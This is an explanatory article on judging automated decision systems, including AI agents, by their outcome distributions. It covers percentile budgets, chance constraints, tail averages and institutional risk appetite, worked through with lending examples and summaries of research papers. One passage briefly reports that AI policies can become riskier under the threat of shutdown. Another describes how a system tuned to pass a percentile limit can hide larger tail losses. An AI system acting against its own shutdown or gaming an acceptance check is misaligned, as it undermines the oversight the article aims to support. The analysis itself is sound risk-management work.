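# Accepting automated decision systems by their distribution of outcomes: percentile budgets and institutional risk appetite

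## What does it mean to accept a system by its distribution of outcomes?

An automated decision system is software that chooses or carries out actions, such as approving loans or moving money, with little or no human review of each one. An institution can accept such a system if its average results, such as expected profit, error rate or loss, are good enough. To judge the system by its distribution of outcomes instead, the institution sets a limit on loss, states how often the system may exceed it, and accepts the system only if it stays within that allowance across the range of conditions it may meet. Operations research, finance and engineering have used this second approach for decades. Its application to AI systems is recent, and the published work consists mostly of preprints whose evidence comes from simulations.

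### The objects and the rule

A scenario is one complete sequence of conditions the system might face. For a lending system, it could be a month in which unemployment jumps, applications double and a credit bureau's data feed fails for three days. Testers draw scenarios from a scenario generator, which is a model or data source that also determines how probable each scenario is. In each scenario, the system acts and the result is a loss, measured in dollars or another unit of harm.

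The limit, B, is the largest loss the institution allows for a given measure. A scenario with a loss above B is an exceedance. A percentile is the smallest loss that is not exceeded in at least a stated share of scenarios. Statisticians also call it a quantile, and banks call it value at risk. If the 95th percentile of monthly loss is $3m, the loss is $3m or less in at least 95% of scenarios. A percentile budget combines a percentile, a limit and a period, for example "monthly loss at the 95th percentile is at most $8m".

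A budget is meaningful only for a particular use of the system and particular assumptions about the world. The mandate defines the use by stating in writing what the system may do, for whom, in which configuration, within which limits and for how long. The uncertainty set defines the assumptions as a collection of probability distributions, or of conditions, under which the limits must hold. An institution needs this set because nobody knows the true probability of a recession or a wave of fraud, and a system that stays within its limit under one estimate may exceed it under another.

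Suppose now that the institution cares about several kinds of loss, L₁, L₂ and so on, and sets a limit B_k for each loss L_k. For each it also picks a tolerance ε_k, the largest probability of an exceedance that it will put up with. It accepts a system only if

P(L_k > B_k) ≤ ε_k for every loss L_k, under every distribution in the uncertainty set.

It then compares performance among the systems that pass, and only among those. Extra profit cannot make up for a broken limit.

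This condition, called a chance constraint, is equivalent to a percentile budget. If the 95th percentile of loss is at most $8m, then at least 95% of scenarios have a loss of $8m or less, so the probability of losing more than $8m is at most 5%. Conversely, if that probability is at most 5%, then the 95th percentile is at most $8m.

Each tolerance applies to a single limit, so three limits with a tolerance of 5% each allow the system to break at least one of them with a probability of up to 15%, if the exceedances never coincide. An institution that wants to cap the overall chance needs a joint constraint, which sets a single probability for all the limits together. The phrase "every distribution" also applies to each limit separately. According to *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026), the worst distribution for one constraint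 may differ from the worst for another.

A lending system can also pass trivially by turning down every applicant, since it then makes no bad loans and meets any limit on credit losses. The comparison of performance would rank it last among the systems that pass, but it would still be chosen if no other system passed. *Structured Stochastic Representations of Integrated Dynamic Strategies* (2026) defines an acceptable policy as one that reaches its goal with probability at least α and runs into unsustainable costs with probability at most β, which would exclude this system.

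### A lending example

Take a bank that tests an automated lending system on simulated months. The monthly loss is $1m in 94% of scenarios, $6m in 5% and $40m in the remaining 1%. The mean loss is

0.94 × $1m + 0.05 × $6m + 0.01 × $40m = $1.64m.

The 95th percentile is the loss at which the cumulative share of scenarios, starting from the smallest loss, first reaches 95%. Losses of $1m or less make up 94% of scenarios, and adding the $6m losses brings the total to 99%. The 95th and 99th percentiles are therefore both $6m.

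The system passes if the bank limits the mean monthly loss to $2m. It fails if the bank limits the 95th percentile to $5m, because the loss is above $5m in 6% of scenarios and the rule allows 5%. If the bank raises the percentile limit to $8m, the system passes, because only the 1% of scenarios with a $40m loss exceed it. Neither percentile result reflects how far the $40m loss is above the limit. The bank can account for this with the tail average, which is the mean loss over a stated worst share of scenarios, such as the worst 5%.

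The bank could also consider a slower, more cautious system that loses $1.9m in every scenario and so passes all three rules. Under the mean rule, both systems pass and the bank prefers the original, which loses $0.26m less in an average month. Under the $5m budget, the original fails, so the bank takes the rival without comparing averages. Under the $8m budget, both pass and the bank again prefers the original. The bank's choice therefore depends on the limit it sets, even though the systems and simulations stay the same.

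The uncertainty set can also change whether the system passes. The bank may doubt that the $40m months have a probability of 1%. The system still passes if the bank wants the $8m budget to hold for any probability up to 4%, but it fails if the bank extends that range to 6%, even though the system's behaviour is the same.

### Where the rule comes from

The chance constraint began as a compromise, because a planner who requires a constraint to hold in every conceivable case may find that the plan costs too much or that no plan satisfies it. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) split the problem of planning over time under uncertainty into two steps. The planner first finds the best probability distributions, then finds decision rules of a prescribed form that come as close to those distributions as possible. The planner was therefore already choosing a distribution and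 using the decision rule to achieve it. Their later paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), states the central idea that a constraint may be violated "up to specified probability limits". It also gives conditions under which the problem becomes an ordinary one with no random elements.

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints* (2025) gives a small example of converting a probability requirement into a fixed safety margin. A controller picks a number u, w is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and u + w must be zero or less with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds exactly when u plus the (1 − ε) percentile of w is zero or less. For ε = 5%, that percentile is about 1.645, so u must be −1.645 or lower. The conversion depends on knowing the distribution of w, which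 is why the uncertainty set matters so much in practice.

Finance has a similar idea, based on capital. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) uses an acceptance set, the set of future values of a financial position that count as acceptable. The risk of a position is the amount of capital its holder must add to bring it into the set. In the lending example, the limit at the 95th percentile is $5m and the system's loss there is $6m, so the system lies outside the set. A reserve of $1m against each month's losses reduces the losses of $1m, $6m and $40m to $0, $5m and $39m, which brings the 95th percentile down to the limit. The system's risk by this measure is therefore $1m.

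It is less obvious that this carries over to AI, because money cannot undo every harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve authors writing in their own names, defines an acceptance set for AI agents (AI models that take consequential actions). The set limits the tail average of each kind of harm, which in their example are financial loss, data exposure and breaches of compliance rules. It separately limits the probability of irreversible catastrophes. A package of controls, such as human review or the ability to reverse an action, brings an agent into the set, as added capital would for a bank. Unlike a dollar of capital, which offsets a dollar of loss, a unit of control has no fixed value. In the monograph's simulation of 500,000 customer sessions, the first units of review capacity cut the 99th percentile of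 financial loss by $4,056 each and the last units by $589 each.

In the same simulation, Nagaraj and Lee found that 53% of the combinations of review and reversibility they tried were acceptable, given a tail limit of $2,500 on financial loss and a tolerance of one in a thousand for catastrophe. Below a certain level of review, no amount of reversibility was enough, because some transfers cannot be reversed. When they scaled the attacker up by half, the acceptable share fell to 38%. Nagaraj and Lee call all their parameters illustrative, so the percentages do not describe real agents. The simulation is useful because it gives a region of acceptable designs instead of a single figure for risk, and shows that the region shrinks as the uncertainty set grows.

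### Names for the rule

"Distributional compliance" is a convenient phrase for meeting every stated limit at its stated percentile or tail average, but it is not a settled term, and searching for it will turn up little. The established name for the full rule, including its clause about every distribution, is a distributionally robust chance constraint. Papers on that subject usually call the set of distributions an "ambiguity set", as *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* does. "Uncertainty set" also has an older, narrower meaning. *A framework of distributionally robust possibilistic optimization* (2022) uses it for the set of all possible scenarios, with no probabilities attached.

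*Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), on scheduling work across computing facilities, compares the main related decision rules. A planner can minimise expected cost, use a chance constraint (for instance, that a job meets its deadline in at least 95% of scenarios), or use a risk measure that penalises bad tail outcomes. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and plans for the worst case in the set of scenarios considered, which gives schedules that are steadier and, on average, more conservative.

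*The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions* (2026) uses "compliance" in this sense. In a test on records of traffic to a language model service, it counts a day as compliant when a percentile measured on that day stays within a contractual budget. For AI regulation, the closest phrase comes from deVadoss's *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which defines the conformance of an AI deployment as a failure rate under a declared mix of contexts, at a declared confidence, within a scope and until an expiry date. That definition limits how often individual tasks fail and, in its basic form, treats every failure as equally harmful, so it is a chance constraint on a single task and does not directly limit a month's total loss. All of deVadoss's numerical evidence is synthetic.

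"Risk budget" can instead refer to an average. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives an organisation a budget for the expected number of tasks that break a policy at any moment. A 10% chance of one violation and a 1% chance of ten simultaneous violations both exactly meet a budget of 0.1. A percentile budget that allows no violations at the 95th percentile would exclude the 10% chance of one violation but, perhaps surprisingly, permit the 1% chance of ten.

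### Duffey's admissibility rule

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes close to stating the whole rule for AI. It treats alignment, the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it, as a property of the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn information into actions. Duffey calls the procedure Monte Carlo Alignment for Policy (MAP-AI). Monte Carlo methods estimate probabilities by running a random simulation many times.

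The procedure starts with a declared scenario generator. Each run draws a possible world from it, with features such as market conditions, adversaries and available tools. A run may also draw a set of values, since an institution may be unsure how to weigh its aims. The policy then acts for a fixed number of steps, and the simulator records the whole trajectory. Testers may oversample dangerous worlds to find failures, but Duffey insists that they compute the reported figures under the declared distribution, because finding a failure does not show that it is likely.

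The testers use the runs to estimate expected utility, the probability that a trajectory violates a constraint, and the tail average of loss, each with a confidence interval. The institution sets two tolerances, ε and κ, and a policy is admissible only if its violation probability is at most ε and its tail average is at most κ. Expected utility then determines the choice among the admissible policies. If a policy fails, the system can escalate the decision to a human if that option is also admissible, and otherwise it declines to act.

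Duffey applies the limits first and considers performance afterwards, as in the formal rule. But he requires a tail limit in addition to the limit on probability, and he pools the constraints into one violation probability, whereas the formal rule keeps a separate tolerance for each loss. The more important difference is that his filter applies only to the one distribution the institution has declared. He asks for sensitivity analyses and says that every result is conditional on the generator, but he does not require a policy to stay within its limits under every distribution in a set.

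Duffey gives numbers for only one of his stress tests. An environment begins in a normal state and at each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of switching to an adverse state, from which it never returns. An aggressive policy gains 1.2 units of utility per normal step and a conservative one gains 1.0. Both lose 2 units per adverse step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when the switch happens. A run violates the constraint if total utility ends at −40 or lower. Duffey ran each policy 200,000 times.

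| | Aggressive policy | Conservative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8.753 | 8.874 |
| Probability of a violation | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Tail average of loss (worst 5% of runs) | 47.4 | 37.6 |
| Verdict | inadmissible | admissible |

The model is small enough that the violation rates can be calculated without simulation. The conservative policy ends at exactly −40 if the switch comes at the first step, which has a probability of 2%, and a single normal step before the switch raises that to −37. The aggressive policy, with its extra penalty, ends below −40 if the switch comes within the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The test involves no AI model, and each policy is a fixed instruction to do the same thing at every step.

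Duffey's result shows, as he says, that two policies with nearly equal averages can have very different tails. But the conservative policy also has the higher expected utility, so an institution that looked only at the mean would have chosen it too. With a slightly different payoff, 1.25 units per normal step, the distributional rule would have reversed a choice based on averages. The aggressive policy would then have the higher average, about 9.6 against 8.9, and its violation probability would still be 7.8%. Duffey claims such a reversal in a later example, where an agent chooses between acting, escalating and aborting, but he gives no figures for it.

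Duffey also gives no values for ε and κ, so the verdicts in the table depend on tolerances that the reader has to guess. Both policies would be refused at a tolerance of 1%, and both would be admitted at a tolerance of 10% with a tail limit of 50. The verdicts depend just as much on where the constraint is set. If only totals below −40 counted as violations, the conservative policy would have none. This sensitivity is consistent with Duffey's view that thresholds are institutional decisions, not objective truths, and that small changes in them can produce large changes in what is admissible.

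Duffey describes the remaining stress tests without giving data. He reports that human overrides reduce tail risk without eliminating it, and that policies tuned for normal conditions can become much riskier under the threat of shutdown. He also reports that a modest rise in the frequency of adverse conditions can disproportionately affect tail risk while leaving expected utility largely unchanged. But in the one model he specifies, raising the chance of switching from 2% to 3% per step cuts the conservative policy's expected utility by about half, from about 8.9 to 4.3, and raises its tail average only from 37.6 to 38.8.

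## Should the limit apply to the average, a percentile, the tail average or the worst case?

In the lending example, the bank's choice of system depends on which statistic it limits as well as on the size of the limit. The usual candidates are the average, a percentile, the tail average and the worst case. Their values for the two lending systems are as follows.

| Monthly loss | Original system | Cautious system |
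|---|---|---|
| Average | $1.64m | $1.9m |
| 95th percentile | $6m | $1.9m |
| Tail average (worst 5%) | $12.8m | $1.9m |
| Worst case | $40m | $1.9m |

The worst 5% of scenarios for the original system consist of the 1% with a $40m loss and four of the five percentage points with a $6m loss. The tail average is therefore

(1% × $40m + 4% × $6m) / 5% = $12.8m.

The original system meets an $8m limit at the 95th percentile but exceeds a $10m limit on the tail average. Shortcuts for calculating the tail average give wrong results when many scenarios share the same loss. Averaging every loss of $6m or more covers 6% of scenarios and gives $11.7m, while averaging only the losses above $6m gives $40m.

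### When the average is enough

The average weights each scenario's loss by its probability. It is the right statistic when losses are small, numerous and independent, and when gains or savings elsewhere can make up for them.

A payments system might make a million decisions a month, each with a 1% chance of a $100 error that the bank refunds. The expected monthly loss is $1m. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly total is only about $10,000. The 95th percentile is then about $1.016m, so a percentile limit would rarely lead the bank to a different decision than a limit on the average.

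Now suppose the errors have a common cause. In 1% of months a faulty update makes every decision wrong, and in all other months there are no errors. Each decision still has a 1% chance of being wrong and the mean is still $1m, but one month in a hundred costs $100m. The 95th percentile is now zero, so it doesn't reveal this risk either. The tail average over the worst 5% of months is $20m.

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, use a two-step example to prove that the cost distributions of individual steps do not determine how often the total exceeds a budget. Each step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under one strategy a single coin toss settles both steps, and under the other each step has its own toss. The average total is 1 in both cases, but the first strategy exceeds a budget of 1 half the time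 and the second a quarter of the time. With ten steps and a budget of 9, the probabilities are one half and 1 in 1,024. Testers can therefore add up the average costs of single decisions to get a monthly average, but they have to run whole months to get a monthly percentile.

The remaining condition, that losses are compensable, is partly a moral judgement. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, accept the mean as the correct target for something like a power or bandwidth budget, where heavy use on one occasion and light use on another really do cancel out. They reject it for harms that good conduct elsewhere does not undo. A month of correct decisions does not reopen a business that closed because the system froze its account. (None of the four statistics shows who bears a loss, so harm to one group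 can disappear in any of them.)

### What a percentile leaves out

A percentile limit suits cases where a large overrun is hardly worse than a small one. Kim and Jang give the example of a maintenance crew's budget of working hours, where going over by three shifts is administratively much the same as going over by one. The tolerance is also easy to state as a frequency, such as one month in twenty.

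A percentile's weakness is that losses beyond it can grow without changing it. If the $40m months in the lending example became $400m months, the 95th percentile would stay at $6m. The mean would rise from $1.64m to $5.24m and the tail average from $12.8m to $84.8m, so even the mean would reflect the larger losses better than the percentile. Banking regulators have replaced a percentile with a tail average in their market-risk rules, partly for this reason.

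The problem gets worse when developers optimise a system to pass the limit. The original lending system failed the $5m limit at the 95th percentile by a single percentage point. To pass, its developers need to bring only one more month in a hundred within the limit, and the cheapest way is to cut some of the $6m losses to $5m. Suppose they cover the cost with loans that earn a little more in normal times but default in a crash, which raises the $40m losses to $60m. The new system loses $1m in 94% of months, $5m in 1%, $6m in 4% and $60m in 1%. It passes, although its mean loss has risen to $1.83m and its tail average to $16.8m.

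Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), derive this behaviour from a model in which investors choose portfolios to maximise expected utility, subject to a cap on the probability that their wealth ends below a floor. Protection costs most in the worst market states, but ending far below the floor counts the same towards the cap as ending just below it. Investors therefore insure the moderately bad states and leave the worst ones uninsured. Basak and Shapiro find that constrained investors often hold more risky assets than unconstrained ones and lose more when losses occur. They propose limiting expected loss instead, so that every extra dollar of loss counts.

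Later models qualify the result. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg find that investors under a percentile constraint tend to reduce market volatility, as regulators would hope, but in some cases raise the probability of extreme losses. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, add sudden price jumps to the model and find that the constrained investor moves towards insuring the whole portfolio, which lessens the problem. All three are theoretical models of an investor who optimises perfectly. For an automated decision system, the danger presumably depends on whether the developers trained or tuned it against the percentile limit, because a system first tested against the limit at acceptance cannot have been optimised to exploit it.

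### Pooling and coherence

When an institution combines risks, the 95th percentile of the total loss can also exceed the sum of the individual 95th percentiles. Suppose two departments of a bank each hold one loan with a 4% chance of losing 100, and the loans are independent. Each loan has no loss in 96% of scenarios, so each department reports a 95th percentile loss of 0. Together, the loans have no loss in only 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of scenarios, so the bank's 95th percentile loss is 100.

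A percentile limit can even favour concentration. If the bank lends twice as much to a single borrower with the same 4% chance of default, it loses 200 in 4% of scenarios, and the 95th percentile is 0 again. By this measure one large loan is safer than two independent smaller ones. The tail average over the worst 5% puts them in the sensible order. It is 160 for the single large loan and 103.2 for the two smaller ones:

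(0.16% × 200 + 4.84% × 100) / 5% = 103.2.

Artzner and colleagues set out four properties that a sound measure of risk should have, and gave the name "coherent" to measures that have them all. In terms of losses, they are:

- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions held together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- Homogeneity: multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
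- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every scenario, its risk is at least as high.
- The risk-free condition: adding a fixed sum of safe capital lowers the risk by that sum.

The mean, the tail average and the worst case have all four properties of a coherent risk measure. The percentile lacks only subadditivity, so requiring coherence rules it out but doesn't determine which of the other three an institution should use.

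Subadditivity matters most to an institution that divides one limit among several units. Suppose a bank wants the tail average of its total loss to stay within $10m and gives three departments tail-average limits of $3m, $3m and $4m, all for the worst 5% of outcomes. If each department complies, the total complies too, however closely the departments' losses are related. With percentile limits, every department can comply while the total exceeds its limit. In a talk on coherent measures, David Heath, one of Artzner's co-authors, said that value at risk can discourage diversification and that a firm cannot use it to allocate limits among its activities.

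The 95th percentile is subadditive in some settings, such as when losses follow a joint normal distribution. It then equals the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. Subadditivity can fail for lumpy losses such as defaults, where nothing happens most of the time and a large loss occurs occasionally. The property also covers only losses that stay the same when added together, whereas a merger of two banks can create new losses by opening a path for contagion.

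Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, encounter the problem of adding percentiles in a simulation of 50 AI purchasing agents that share a risk limit of $250,000. For each purchase, a ledger charges the 95th percentile of the loss remaining after refunds and cancellations, which is 52 cents per dollar spent. It blocks any purchase that would take total charges over the limit. Actual losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs of the basic simulation, partly because the average loss was only 25 cents per dollar. But when a shared trigger prompted many agents to buy at once and also cut the average recoverable share of spending from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

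The choice of a percentile only partly explains this shortfall, because charging the tail average would also have been too little. In the simulation's normal conditions, the tail average over the worst 5% is about 59 cents per dollar, but purchases made during the burst lost 75 cents per dollar on average. Subadditivity protects an institution only if it calculates each tail average for the conditions that actually occur, including the shared trigger.

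### How the tail average works

The definition of the tail average seems to require finding the percentile first and then averaging the losses beyond it. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, published in 2000, does both in one step. For the worst 5%,

tail average = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / 5% },

where L is the loss, E stands for the expected value, and t is any trial amount. One way to picture t is as a reserve. The second term is then the expected loss in excess of the reserve, multiplied by 20. A small reserve leaves a lot of excess loss, and a large one is costly in itself.

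For the original lending system, t = $1m gives $13.8m, t = $5m gives $13m, t = $6m gives $12.8m and t = $8m gives $14.4m. The minimum, $12.8m, is the tail average, and it occurs at the 95th percentile, t = $6m.

The formula makes the tail average practical to optimise. If the loss in every scenario is a convex function of the design choices (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the overall minimum), the whole expression is convex too. With a finite list of scenarios and linear losses, the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves easily. Percentile limits usually lack this property. Kim and Jang describe chance constraints as intractable in general and the tail average as a safe substitute, because a system whose tail average is within B also has its percentile within B.

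The tail average also has a close connection with the uncertainty set. Artzner and colleagues showed that scenario-based methods can produce every coherent measure. More exactly, a coherent measure is the highest mean loss across some set of probability distributions. For the tail average over the worst 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no scenario more than 20 times as likely as the institution's own estimate. In the lending example, the most pessimistic of these gives the $40m months a probability of 20% and the $6m months the other 80%, and the mean is

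0.2 × $40m + 0.8 × $6m = $12.8m.

By limiting the tail average, an institution can choose how far to trust the estimated probabilities, because it sets the share of worst scenarios to average over. Averaging over all scenarios gives the ordinary mean, and limiting that amounts to trusting the probabilities completely. Over the worst 1%, the tail average is $40m, the same as the worst case, so limiting it amounts to not trusting them at all.

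The main failing of the tail average is that it is still an average. A system that lost $12.8m in each of its worst 5% of months would have the same tail average as the original lending system. If the bank had $20m of capital, this system would never ruin it, but the original would do so in one month out of a hundred. In *Measuring the Risk of Large Losses*, Giesecke, Schmidt and Weber (2008) criticise value at risk, but they prefer utility-based shortfall risk to the tail average. Their measure can give very large losses more than proportional weight.

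### The worst case

The worst case is the largest loss in any scenario under consideration, however unlikely. A limit on it suits harm that an institution will not accept at any probability and can rule out by design. If the lending system has authority to lend at most $20m in a month, it cannot lose more than $20m of principal on that month's loans, and the institution can know this without estimating the chance of a recession.

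Simulation is a poor way to establish a worst case. In the lending example, there is a 37% chance that 100 simulated months will include no $40m month, and testers would then report a worst case of $6m or less. The result also depends on which scenarios the testers include, and adding one far-fetched scenario can turn a pass into a fail. If the generator allows losses of any size, as a normal distribution does, there is no worst case.

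### Why percentiles are easier to check

After a system has run for a while, an institution can check a percentile limit by counting how often outcomes exceed it, without knowing by how much. A tail average also depends on the sizes of those outcomes, and most of the information about it comes from a handful of observations. In the 37% of samples that contain no $40m month, the estimated tail average would be at most $6m, so the original lending system would pass a $10m limit that it actually breaks.

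Statisticians have a more formal version of this complaint, based on a property called elicitability. A statistic is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which its true value has the best expected score. Such a rule can be used to rank rival forecasts against actual outcomes. Squared error works for the mean. For the 95th percentile, the score is 0.95 times the gap between forecast and actual loss when the forecast is too low, and 0.05 times the gap when it is too high. Lower scores are better.

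No such rule exists for the tail average alone, and the lending example is enough to prove it. Take the original system, whose tail average is $12.8m, and a second system that always loses exactly $12.8m. If a valid scoring rule existed, a forecast of $12.8m would have the best expected score for both. Now toss a fair coin each month to decide which system to use. The expected score of any forecast is then the average of its scores for the two systems, so $12.8m must again be best. But the combined distribution has a loss of $40m in 0.5% of months and $12.8m in 50%, which gives a tail average of

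(0.5% × $40m + 4.5% × $12.8m) / 5% = $15.52m.

The rule would reward the wrong answer, so it cannot be valid.

The percentile and the tail average are jointly elicitable, which means that there are scoring rules for the pair under which the best forecast states both values correctly. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula suggests why, since the percentile is the value of t that minimizes its expression and the tail average is that minimum. An institution can therefore compare tail-average forecasts as long as each comes with a percentile forecast.

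Elicitability is also about ranking forecasts, not testing whether one system stays within a limit. The more practical difficulty is that there are few large losses. Kim and Jang's guarantee for the percentile rule holds for any distribution, but their guarantee for the tail average depends on the range of possible losses, so someone has to be able to say how large a loss could be.

### Training against a mean limit or a per-episode limit

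Two preprints from August 2026 compare these rules in simulation. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, to train agents to play the survival game Craftax. In the main task, an agent could get food by killing harmless creatures or by farming, and each killing counted as a violation. An agent trained without any penalty killed creatures in 95% of games.

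One method limited the mean number of violations per episode. Another applied a limit to each episode separately, and the agent lost nearly all credit for its score if it killed more than once. A simpler method deducted a fixed penalty for each killing. Singh and colleagues trained each version three times and compared agents with similar average scores over about 2,400 episodes.

| | Per-episode limit | Limit on the mean | Fixed penalty |
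|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Episodes with at least one killing | 56% | 48% | 76% |
| Episodes with more than one | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Mean killings in the worst 10% of episodes | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

The agent with the per-episode limit kept to its budget almost perfectly and scored about as well as the mean-limited agent. A control experiment suggests that the training objective was responsible. Singh and colleagues gave a penalty-trained agent the same running count of violations that the per-episode agent received, but its worst episodes did not improve as much.

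The contrast with the mean limit is smaller than it sounds, though. The paper's abstract describes the two agents as having the same budget, but the mean-limited agent was limited to an average of 0.5 killings per episode, not 1. It also killed slightly less, about 0.49 times per episode against 0.56. The per-episode rule kept the killings from being concentrated in a few episodes, but it did not lower the average.

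The gap was much wider in a second task, where the violation was cutting more than eight units of wood. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the mean-limited agent. But Singh and colleagues matched these agents by score, not by the strictness of their limits, and one training run collapsed.

A looser budget did not improve the score in the killing task. The score was 34.2 with a budget of one killing, 34.0 with two and 33.2 with four, while the average number of killings in the worst 10% of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. The experiment supports looking beyond the mean, but it does not help choose between a percentile and a tail average, because no agent was trained under either. Singh and colleagues mention an agent with a tail-average constraint as a natural addition.

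### Choosing under a percentile or a tail-average limit

Kim and Jang make that comparison directly. They consider strategies that use up a resource over time, such as a series of treatments for sepsis, and pick the one with the best outcome among those that meet a budget. Their four main tests simulate sepsis treatment, tumour treatment, intensive care and engine maintenance, and the last two are built partly from real data. The true results of every strategy are known in all four. They add random errors of about 15% to the figures that the rules use, to imitate imperfect predictions.

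In the sepsis simulation, a limit on the mean allowed strategies that often exceeded the budget of 12 treatments. Of the 21 strategies, 12 met the budget on average, but five of those had more than a 20% chance of exceeding it. The strategies selected under the mean limit went over budget 42.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% under a chance constraint that allowed at most a 20% chance of going over.

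Kim and Jang compare survival under each rule with survival under the best strategy whose true mean is within the budget. In this case, survival was 3.5 percentage points below that benchmark under the mean rule and 26.6 points below it under the stricter chance constraint. Averaged over all budgets, the shortfall under the chance constraint ranged from 9.5 to 16.9 points across the four environments. A treatment budget that loses this many simulated lives would need a very good justification, and an institution should estimate such losses before it tightens a tolerance. The losses can also be small. In data from a trial of an app for reducing alcohol consumption, with a budget of 15 notifications, switching from the mean rule to the chance constraint cut the estimated overrun probability from 14.9% to 11.5% and reduced engagement only from 2.66 to 2.63 uses.

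The tail-average rule was stricter still. At a tolerance of 20%, the selected strategies went over budget between 6% and 12% of the time under the chance constraint, depending on the environment, and between 1% and 3% under the tail average. Some of this difference is inevitable, because Kim and Jang apply the same budget to both rules and a tail average is never lower than the percentile at the same level. An institution that switches from a percentile to a tail average and keeps the same limit therefore makes its rule stricter.

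When Kim and Jang compared the rules at equal overrun rates instead, the outcomes differed by less than 0.6 percentage points in three of the four environments. The tail average did better by 4.9 points in engine maintenance, but this came from a single either-or choice at one budget. The two rules led to much the same trade-offs in these tests and differed mainly in what the tolerance meant. Under the chance constraint, the tolerance capped how often overruns happened, and actual overruns rose with it, whereas under the tail average the same setting led to very different overrun rates across environments and had to be calibrated in each. Kim and Jang still recommend the tail average where harm grows with the size of the overrun, as with a lifetime limit on exposure to a toxic drug.

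When no strategy passed, the rule returned no recommendation. At a tolerance of 5%, this happened in 2.9% of intensive care cases under the chance constraint and 8.6% under the tail-average limit. In engine maintenance, the figures were 20.7% and 32.6%. With a maintenance budget of two crew-hours, no strategy met the chance constraint until the tolerance reached 13%, and none met the tail-average limit until it reached 30%. Kim and Jang regard an empty result as useful because the decision-maker learns that the budget is not achievable at the stated tolerance.

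In the sepsis and tumour simulations, both rules always found at least one acceptable strategy, probably because each set of candidates included one that used almost none of the resource on average. In the other two environments, the candidates that used the least still used about one unit. A strategy of hardly ever treating anyone passes under any of the four statistics, as does the lending system that turns down every applicant. In the sepsis simulation, the lowest survival rate among the candidates was 9.9%.

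## What does a percentile budget say about an institution's risk appetite?

Choosing a statistic leaves open how large the limit should be and how often the system may exceed it. The institution has to settle both by deciding how much risk it is willing to bear. Banks and their supervisors have a vocabulary for this decision, much of it from the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Board is an international body that coordinates financial regulation. Its main definitions are:

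- Risk capacity is the most risk an institution can take on with its current resources before it breaches a constraint, such as its capital requirements or its obligations to customers.
- Risk appetite is the total level and the types of risk that the institution is willing to take on, within its capacity, to achieve its aims.
- Risk limits are numbers that divide this appetite among business lines, legal entities and kinds of risk.

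The Financial Stability Board avoids the term "risk tolerance" because writers give "tolerance", "appetite" and "limits" slightly different meanings. *Acting under uncertainty* (Balan and Zamil, 2026) compares two banking supervisors that have written down how much risk they accept in their own work. Canada's supervisor calls this its "appetite", while the European Central Bank's supervisory arm prefers "tolerance" because a supervisor does not seek out risk as a bank does. The paper treats the two words as names for the same boundary. In a chance constraint, "tolerance" has the narrower meaning of the permitted probability of an exceedance, ε.

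Suppose the bank in the lending example has $20m of capital above its regulatory minimum, so its capacity is a $20m loss. If the board will accept losing more than $8m in one month out of twenty, it can adopt the earlier budget of $8m at the 95th percentile. The original lending system meets that budget even though it loses $40m in some months, which exceeds the bank's capacity. The board could exclude such a system by adding a second budget further into the tail, such as $20m at the 99.9th percentile.

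### The settings of a budget

A percentile budget has four settings: the percentile, the limit, the period and the unit counted. The percentile and the limit mean little without each other. For example, the original lending system has a monthly loss of $1m at the 90th percentile and $6m at the 95th, and both figures are correct.

The right pair also depends on what the budget is for. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, advises decision-makers to use different figures from the same distribution of possible costs. They can set contractors an ambitious target while funders, who typically have a low risk appetite, hold a reserve against overruns.

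The period is easier to overlook. If the chance of an exceedance is ε in each of n independent periods, the chance of at least one exceedance is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Chance of an exceedance in a month | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected number in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.12 |
| 0.43% | 5% | 0.05 |

A board that thinks of 5% as rare may not realize that a limit with a 5% chance of being exceeded each month will be exceeded at least once in almost half of all years. If it wants a 5% chance per year, it needs a limit at roughly the 99.6th percentile of monthly loss.

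These conversions assume that months are independent, but they often aren't, because a recession or a faulty update can affect several months in a row. If each month has a 5% chance of an exceedance, the chance of at least one in a year can be anywhere from 5%, if exceedances always occur in all twelve months together, to 60%, if a year never has more than one. The expected number is 0.6 a year in every case, so when exceedances cluster, fewer years have any, but those years have more of them.

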